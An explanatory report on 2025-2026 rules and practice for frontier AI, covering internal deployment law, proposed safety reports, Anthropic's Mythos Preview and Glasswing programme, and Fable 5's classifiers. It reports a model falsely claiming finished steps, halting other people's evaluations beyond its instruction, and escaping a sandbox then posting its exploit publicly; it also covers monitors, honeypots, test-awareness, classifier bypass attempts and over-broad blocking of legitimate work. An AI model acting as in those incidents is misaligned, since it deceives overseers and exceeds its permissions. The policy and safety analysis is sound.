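*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five companies took part in the winter survey: the three from the summer plus Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute asked whether outside safety tests had finished before staff started using a model widely. One company said they had, one said only the tests for scheming, situational awareness and hacking had, and one said the tests finished afterwards. The third was very probably OpenAI, since the institute later urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". The formal requirements that companies reported ranged from none to the same effort for internal and external deployment.

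OpenAI gave a fuller answer in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), describing a monitor that runs on all of its standard internal coding agents. A strong reasoning model reads each agent's full conversation, including its written reasoning and tool use, and alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent or break company rules. Google DeepMind, answering a related question about warning authorities of a model too dangerous to release, said it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Nobody outside the companies checked these answers, so they show what developers were willing to claim.

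### Three sets of rules and a bill

During 2025, lawmakers began to require what METR and Apollo had asked companies to do voluntarily. The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July, California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
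|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Published 10 July 2025; the AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| What triggers a report | Three months passing, or another reasonable schedule | The same | Placing a model on the market; later, a material change |
| Content | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | How the developer uses the model, including on other models; security measures |
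| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Public? | No, but the company's safety framework is | No, but the framework is | No |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 2 to 15 days, by severity |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it "extensively" internally. The law sets no minimum standard for how strict the framework must be.

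The regular summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services. The clause, quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, allows them to be quarterly or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". Most accounts simply call them quarterly.

The public does not see these summaries. Californians can normally request state documents under the Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts reports on internal use, according to the statute's text at Counsel Stack. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of internal models. Amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

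A company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A preview for a few partners therefore appears to require a public report, while the internal use before it requires only a confidential summary.

Kwon and Casper find several gaps in these rules. SB 53 does not define "extensively", which could mean many users, long use or heavy reliance on the results. A developer can argue that a model is still under development even when half its engineers depend on it. The company also decides when a changed model needs a new disclosure. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then adjusts it daily through February with further training, new tools and new workflows. Each change looks minor, yet by March the system may be much more capable. The company's next summary gives its own account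 of the risk and need not include the test data behind it.

California keeps no register of the companies the law covers and cannot independently check a summary. The state relies heavily on incident reports, which come after something has gone wrong, and on employees who raise concerns. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and companies must give them an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on any investigation. The amendments removed this protection for contractors.

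New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text on internal use as SB 53 and also leaves "extensively" undefined. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Large developers must register with the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so the state will know which companies to question, but the register does not list the models they run internally. The act gives companies less time to report an incident than SB 53 does, but it has no whistleblower protections and covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

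The European rules need more interpretation. The AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal use within the EU. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that a company could claim this exemption for a model that speeds up work on its commercial products. For general-purpose models, the Act refers instead to placing them on the market. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. On this untested reading, most internally used models fall under the Act.

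The Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the Act, and other companies must show compliance another way. The Code defines "use" to include use by the developer. Signatories must assess whether a model can automate AI research, and they must guard against insider threats, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. Their report to the European AI Office must describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

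Kwon and Casper conclude that the AI Office will learn little about purely internal models, because the detailed report is due when a company places a model on the market. Before then, the regulator mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety process. This fits poorly with their reading of the recital. If internal use in a working system counts as placing the model on the market, the detailed report should be due then. Companies and the AI Office will have to settle which view applies. Updates also depend on the developer's judgement, because a developer must revise its report only when it has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety argument no longer holds.

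The fourth framework in Kwon and Casper's study is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the US Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and parameters, more than either state can. But its ban on releasing a model without complying would apply only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could break its duty to take part for years with an internal model, and the department would not know to request its parameters unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

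One remedy would be to base duties on what a system does, for example whether staff rely on it for important work or it can reach sensitive infrastructure. This targets the danger well, but the regulator has to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power a model has used in operation would be easier to verify, though a heavily used model isn't necessarily dangerous. Kwon and Casper set out these options without choosing between them.

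Companies can reasonably object that detailed reports would expose trade secrets through leaks or public records laws. Kwon and Casper accept the concern but point to industries that have dealt with it. US nuclear regulators keep inspectors inside power plants, and drug companies submit trial plans to the government before they test on people, and neither arrangement makes everything public. An AI regulator would need secure facilities and qualified staff to do the same.

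### Two proposals for what to report

The laws leave companies to decide most of what goes into a report on internal use. In 2026, two groups proposed more detailed contents for these reports. In April, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a common standard that would satisfy the rules of California, New York and the EU. Charnock and colleagues, researchers at MATS in Berkeley, drew up a list of questions for developers to answer.

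Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively" to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper use almost the same words. Charnock and colleagues reject this definition and count any model that does "privileged tasks" at its developer, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Delaney and colleagues include unreleased models, as well as released models that have more abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters inside the company.

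Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to the public, and its own engineers use the identical product to check changes to the software that trains its next model. This is not internal deployment under Apollo's definition, because customers have the same assistant, but it is under Charnock's, because the assistant is doing a privileged task. If the assistant misses or hides a fault, the error can pass into the next model, and the assistant's public availability does not reduce the damage. Under Delaney's definition, the answer depends on permissions. If the engineers' copy can reach training code that no customer's copy can, it probably counts as expanded access.

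The boundary is less sharp than this example suggests, because Stix and colleagues treat instructions and connected databases as part of a "system". A public model with special internal instructions might then be a separate system that only the company can use. This may explain why Kwon and Casper can use Claude Code, a commercial product, as an example of internal deployment. Charnock's definition excludes an unreleased model that only the marketing department uses, to draft advertisements, because it does no privileged task, although it counts as internal under Apollo's definition. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies will very probably use any such model for privileged work as well, and they prefer to discuss the dangers of secrecy separately, under "unreleased models".

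Delaney and colleagues propose that each company write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The case would cover the means, motive and opportunity for two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses or steals it. To judge a model's means, a company could report the share of its own programming tasks that the model can complete. To test for motive, it could place the model in "honeypots", situations where the model seems to have a chance to do harm unwatched. To assess opportunity, it could list the model's permissions and test whether the monitoring catches staged attacks.

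The three kinds of evidence will stay valid for different lengths of time. An argument that a model is too weak to do damage stops holding as models improve. Controls can fail in ways nobody foresaw, so the company has to keep attacking its monitoring to check that it works. Delaney and colleagues expect the safety case to depend mostly on motive in the long run. Motive is also the hardest to measure, since a model may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

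A company following the standard would report on any internal system that is riskier than those it has released, for example because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a new system undermines the previous safety case, the company would send the regulator an update within 14 days. A helpful-only copy of a public model could require an update, but a bug fix would not. The company would also report every three months, even without a major change, in case many small changes have added up. Under the standard, companies would argue that internal deployment is safe, but with a 14-day limit, staff could be using a new model before the regulator reads the argument. METR and Apollo wanted companies to test models before using them internally.

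The standard also requires a company to show that its internal system adds no meaningfully greater risk than public AI systems and other tools already do. This comparison keeps the report focused on new risks and doesn't require companies to prove that a model carries zero risk, which none could do. But it also means the permitted risk rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company could similarly defend weak internal governance rules by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

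Charnock and colleagues pose 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They would start with four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the software that trains its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

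The last answer would probably be the most useful to a regulator. If people check only a small share of the changes AI makes to the training process, a mistake or sabotage is more likely to reach the next model. A low figure would also embarrass the company, and Charnock and colleagues accept that this answer may belong in a private report.

Trade secrets are a bigger problem for some of the other questions. If a company reveals how much computing power its internal models use, rivals may learn about a new model months early or speed up their own research in response. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded or relative figures and giving the exact ones to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. Companies already publish some details of this kind. For example, Anthropic disclosed that staff using Mythos Preview reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

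A report on safeguards could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model that gets hold of it. Charnock and colleagues argue that a company can usually safely describe the methods it uses to train good behaviour, but should describe the particular monitors that catch bad behaviour only in outline. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a confidential annex, because a disloyal employee could use a description of how the company watches its staff to avoid detection. But secrecy can also keep outsiders from finding weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which he could do only because the company gave him access.

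Neither group has measured how much of a burden the reports would be. Charnock and colleagues expect the main burden to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and work out who reports on them. They expect later reports to reuse tests the company already runs for system cards. They would require a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, but admit that such changes may be frequent and that companies might rush the reports. Delaney and colleagues limit the work by allowing a short report when little has changed.

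A dishonest report would be hard to detect under either proposal. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because SB 53 requires them to publish a framework that anyone can later compare with what happened. The public cannot check the confidential summaries this way, so the safeguard is weak for them. Giving outside evaluators direct access to the models is a stronger check, but SB 53 does not require it. Charnock and colleagues point to a joint risk assessment in early 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models.

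## Claude Mythos Preview goes to selected partners only, April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. About 50 organisations got access for defensive security work. Anthropic hoped to sell similarly capable models to ordinary users once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers.

### Six weeks inside the company

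Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic's staff could use the model for at least six weeks before the announcement. This is correct, since Anthropic first released it internally on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues took the date from Anthropic's system card, so they do not confirm it independently. A small testing group had used the model earlier, during the 24-hour alignment review.

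Some people outside Anthropic also had access to the model during the six weeks. Anthropic shared early versions with some outside pilot users, and *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the partner programme, says that by 7 April many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". Anthropic has not given the date of first outside access. If "several" means three, the earliest partners got access about three weeks after staff did.

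With earlier models, employees could start using a checkpoint as soon as it had passed the tests that run during training. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its agentic coding tools for a day while a team ran about a dozen checks in parallel. The team replayed a week of real requests from internal coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own parameters, which it refused to do. The model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, but the team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals, and research leaders lifted the block.

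The review missed the worst behaviour. Over the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. When a researcher asked one of these versions to stop a single evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In a test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its exploit unprompted on several public websites. Anthropic attributes the review's failure partly to the short window and partly to the difficulty of simulating the long working sessions in which such behaviour appears. It changed the training and reports no equally severe incident with the final version.

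Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, rates the danger of the model causing serious harm on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. Both can be true because people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely. In the update, Anthropic also admits errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and says the same standard of work would be inadequate for stronger models.

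Outside testers also had access to the model before the announcement. METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, both evaluated it. In another outside test, an early version found four of the five key ideas in an unpublished machine-learning problem, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those ideas. Time limits held the model back, as did its poor judgement about which of its ideas were good.

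### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview "largely" because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find what it describes as thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

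Claude's ability to exploit software flaws improved more sharply than its ability to find them. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this into a formal test of 250 trials for Mythos Preview, each starting from a known crash in Firefox 147, and the model built exploits reliably. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, even when the model had started from a different crash. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so an attack on a real user would have needed more steps.

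*Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the decision with OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 and defends both. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what people might do with fake text, whereas Anthropic could point to specific holes in software that nearly everyone uses. But for most of the flaws, the public had to take Anthropic's word. It had published details only of some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will later prove the company had the finding in April, without revealing the finding in the meantime.

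The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided independent evidence that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

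The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test covers known kinds of weakness in a practice environment, so it does not confirm the thousands of zero-days either. The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. AISI drew no strong conclusion from that failure because the model got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computers.

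In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and "Cooling Tower", a range no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck, but the "Cooling Tower" result is harder to attribute to chance. An evaluation of one checkpoint can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the product keeps its name.

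### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the partner programme Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Google also builds models that compete with Claude. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. The stated criterion was that an organisation builds or maintains critical software, so that fixing its code protects everyone who relies on it.

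Anthropic expected partners to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure individual computers and run mock attacks on their systems. It offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

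The safeguards relied on choosing trustworthy users. Anthropic ran classifiers that sorted suspicious activity into three groups: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; risky uses with some legitimate purpose, such as developing an exploit; and common uses, such as searching for vulnerabilities. For Glasswing partners, these classifiers flagged activity but did not block it. Classifiers for chemical and biological weapons stayed in force. Anthropic also urged partners not to let the model work where a reckless action could cause damage that is hard to reverse.

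Partners had light reporting duties: they would share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that by late May Anthropic had let partners pass their findings to more people, including regulators and open-source maintainers. Before then, partners had less freedom to share details of flaws they found in other people's software.

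Most organisations that run important systems had no access in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were thinly represented in the first group. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing TechCrunch, reports that a Financial Times source named countries friendly to the United States, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

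That brought the total to about 200 organisations. In the same post, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply for versions of Anthropic's public models with some cyber safeguards removed, but those models were weaker than Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a larger verified-access programme that also covered newer models.

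### Flaws found, confirmed and repaired

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical, and fewer false alarms than it expects from human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. These numbers come from people who know the code, but Anthropic chose which numbers to publish, and nobody outside the programme has audited the 10,000 figure.

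Anthropic published more about its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security researchers, mostly from six outside firms working with Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by then, 75 had been fixed.

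VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks the scan through Anthropic's dashboard and public ledger of findings. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities. The table combines VulnCheck's counts with the May total that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The reported flaws include those since fixed.

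| 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Listed as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June | 23,019 | 1,596 | 27 |
| September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 |

By November, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about from the ledger. The true share is probably higher, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and the ledger was behind from the start. VulnCheck found 27 fixes listed in June, although Anthropic had counted 75 in May among the most serious flaws alone. The ledger also omits flaws that partners fixed in their own products, such as Mozilla's 271. It is therefore a poor measure of Project Glasswing as a whole, but the low share of fixes is still a concern for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

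The volunteer maintainers were already struggling with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic could not keep up either. On 8 October it said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It began offering maintainers a tool to request scans and check the results themselves, and it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who wanted all the findings at once.

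Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had worked through 34 of them by November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Anthropic claimed at the time that 94.2% of the findings it had checked were real. Both results can be accurate, because Stenberg's cover a single, heavily examined program and Anthropic's cover only the findings that reviewers had checked so far. VulnCheck also objects that 1,654 entries in the ledger are duplicates and that Anthropic has withdrawn another 419. A duplicate can be a real flaw, but finding it again does not improve security.

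VulnCheck could trace 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found evidence that attackers had used two of them. It treats the low number of exploited flaws as a sign that the findings matter little, but the number would also be low if the programme got flaws repaired before criminals found them.

### Does a head start protect anyone?

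The case for Glasswing depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers can find them. Suppose a defender's model finds a flaw in April and an attacker gets an equally good model in December. By then, someone has to confirm the flaw, tell the maintainer, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. If any step is unfinished, the attacker can use their model to find the same flaw and exploit it.

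In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In AISI's May tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview's April result on "The Last Ones", finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Six months is enough time to patch a single flaw and publish its details, which takes roughly two months. Anthropic reports that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, and by convention researchers wait about 45 days after a patch before they publish the details, so that users can update. The difficulty is the number of flaws waiting to be checked and fixed. Between September and November, the list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000, the number reported to maintainers by about 2,800 and the number listed as fixed by 15. Many of the 12,000 will turn out to be minor, duplicate or wrong, but somebody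 has to check them to find out which.

A company that finds a flaw in its own service can repair it without waiting for anyone else. Cloudflare runs its own systems, and Mozilla can send Firefox updates to its users. Anthropic saw the same advantage with Opus 4.7, a public model. Business customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. The head start is much less useful to a hospital that depends on old equipment, or to the users of a program with one unpaid maintainer.

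A published patch can help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was and anyone who has not installed it remains exposed. Anthropic acknowledges that models like Mythos Preview cut the time and cost of turning a flaw into an attack, so users have to update faster than before.

The Firefox test offers some support for the strategy. Mythos Preview kept choosing the same two flaws, so defenders who fix what their model finds probably remove much of what an attacker could find with a similar model. But when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, the model still did better than earlier models with what remained, so fixing the best targets makes attacks harder but doesn't end them. Many partners now use the model to check new code before it ships, which may have a longer-lasting benefit because it doesn't add to the queue of old flaws.

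Howard worried that withholding GPT-2 would hold back small defenders more than well-funded attackers. That worry applies more strongly here, because the organisations that most needed time, such as water utilities and small software projects, mostly joined late or not at all. A public release in April would have given them the model, but attackers would have got it the same day, and finding flaws was never the slowest part of the defenders' work.

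### Publicity and computing capacity

The security researcher Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that journalists repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically, that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch, and that the company was asking for trust instead of publishing details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

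The public evidence doesn't settle that last point. AISI's April results show Mythos Preview clearly ahead of other models at carrying out attacks, which is different from finding unknown flaws. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models must reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, but Anthropic ran the test itself and compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models. Early public records also provided little evidence. In April, VulnCheck found 40 catalogue entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

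In May, before Schneier wrote, Anthropic explained that it was withholding details because describing a flaw before users have installed the fix puts them at risk. This is standard practice in computer security, and it answers the complaint about missing details for recent findings, but it is less convincing for old ones. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's own 90-day deadline and still unpublished. The publicity was certainly valuable to Anthropic, but that does not mean the danger was invented, and a company seeking only attention might not have turned away paying customers.

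Anthropic may also have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Mythos Preview was expensive, and Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic's stated reasons concern cyber risk and missing safeguards, though its use of the word "largely" allows for others. The public release in June does not show whether safety or capacity mattered more, because Fable 5's strict filters fit Anthropic's explanation and its lower price fits the capacity explanation. Anthropic has not published how much computing power it had free in April, which would help answer the question.

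## One model released with two levels of safeguards, June to November 2026

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing that only partners could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Project Glasswing partners got the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Anthropic told them to expect Mythos 5 to be about as good as Mythos Preview, or somewhat better. The public therefore waited at least nine weeks longer than the partners for roughly the same ability in work outside the subjects blocked in Fable 5.

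Capacity limited the public launch as well. Anthropic could not predict demand, so it included Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge subscribers separately for it after that.

### What happens to a blocked request

Suppose a nurse asked Fable 5, in its first week, what a patient's blood test means. The launch classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, so one of them would probably flag the question and stop Fable from responding. Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the app would tell the nurse about the switch. The older model's answer may be just as good for a blood test.

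A company that builds software on the model has to set up this transfer itself, through what Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* calls the Fallback API. Otherwise, its software has to handle a refusal.

Anthropic made its classifiers broad. The cyber classifiers covered exploits and other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance or moving from one machine to another. The biology classifiers caught most biology requests of any kind. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of blocked biology questions was sometimes comically broad, though he still thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available.

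Transferring high-risk requests to Opus 4.8 only protects people if the older model is less able to complete them. When researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is too strong as a general rule. The classifiers withhold only what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 4.8.

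When Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations with the transfer switched off, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but that test did not include attempts to bypass them. Testers in an external bug bounty found no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible.

### The safeguard that users could not see

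Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against its use in developing frontier language models. This safeguard gave no notice when it acted, so a machine-learning engineer could not tell whether it had affected her work. Anthropic explained in a message quoted by the software developer Simon Willison that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one can be aimed more narrowly and causes very few false alarms, so Anthropic could ship it sooner. The company now called this "the wrong tradeoff".

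On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to say that flagged requests of this kind would instead visibly go to an Opus model, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did.

Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the AI development category altogether. Unlike a bioweapons classifier, which protects people outside the company, a classifier for AI development also protects the company from competitors. Thezvi read it mainly as a measure against rivals who would use Fable to train their own frontier models. Making the safeguard visible answered the complaint about secrecy but not the objection that it protects Anthropic from competitors.

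### What approved users are spared

Mythos is, in effect, the shared model with only the safeguards that restrict one profession's work removed, so calling it "the version without safeguards" is misleading. Glasswing partners had the cyber classifiers lifted but kept those for biology and chemistry. Anthropic planned the reverse for biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cyber ones on. A vaccine researcher with approved access who asked for help attacking a server would still be blocked.

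Anthropic monitored users of both Fable and Mythos and retained their data for 30 days, though it promised not to train new models on the data. Many business customers are subject to contracts or laws that forbid such retention, so in September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the records on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Automated checks still run, but by default the customer does any human review, so a company may be the one to investigate its own staff. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the system as giving complete privacy while remaining state-of-the-art at catching misuse. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention.

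### Who got what, from version 5 to 5.2

The boundary between the two products moved several times in five months, and most of the moves happened between model releases.

| 2026 | Change for public users of Fable | Who could use Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with cyber, most biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation blocked | Project Glasswing partners |
| 1 July | A new cyber classifier flags more routine coding | A set of US organisations |
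| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology transfers | No change |
| 21 August | No change | Also Claude Enterprise customers, through a code scanner only |
| 1 September (version 5.1) | Searching for vulnerabilities allowed; about 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session | A set of US organisations and the first life scientists |
| 9 November (version 5.2) | About 55% fewer blocks in early tests | Organisations that pass one of two verification programmes |

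The July change followed a suspension of both models under US export controls. The new classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that it also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Fable therefore became more restrictive for programmers in July and less restrictive later.

Security teams qualify through the Cyber Verification Program, which covers defensive work on systems they are authorised to protect. Until autumn, the program offered only Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic's less capable lines, with reduced safeguards. By version 5.2, teams could apply for Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1 as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Glasswing members also moved to this program in October.

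Anthropic developed a separate Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It lifts the biology restrictions for professional research and leaves every other safeguard in place. IntuitionLabs described the program as invitation-only after the September release, but in November Anthropic was inviting researchers to apply. Anthropic has published less about how it decides which applicants to approve than about the access they receive.

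Customers can also use Mythos without passing either check. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind to give, because a malicious user can steer the model. A user who receives only a finished result, such as a patch, can do much less harm. From 21 August, Enterprise customers could therefore run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code, lists flaws and suggests repairs for a person to approve. They can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic is working with security firms to put Mythos behind similar narrow interfaces in their products. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* confirms that Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 this way without verification.

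The argument is sound for patches but somewhat weaker for lists of flaws. Much commercial software contains open-source code, so customers who scan their own programs can also find flaws in other people's. Anthropic limits the tool to code that the customer owns. A paying business customer is also easier to identify than an anonymous subscriber, which probably deters more misuse than the interface does.

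### How often legitimate work is blocked

Anthropic has published only one overall rate, the launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, which includes harmful requests that the classifiers correctly stopped. The figure is also an average over all users, so a toxicologist may see a transfer in nearly every session while a marketing copywriter may never see one.

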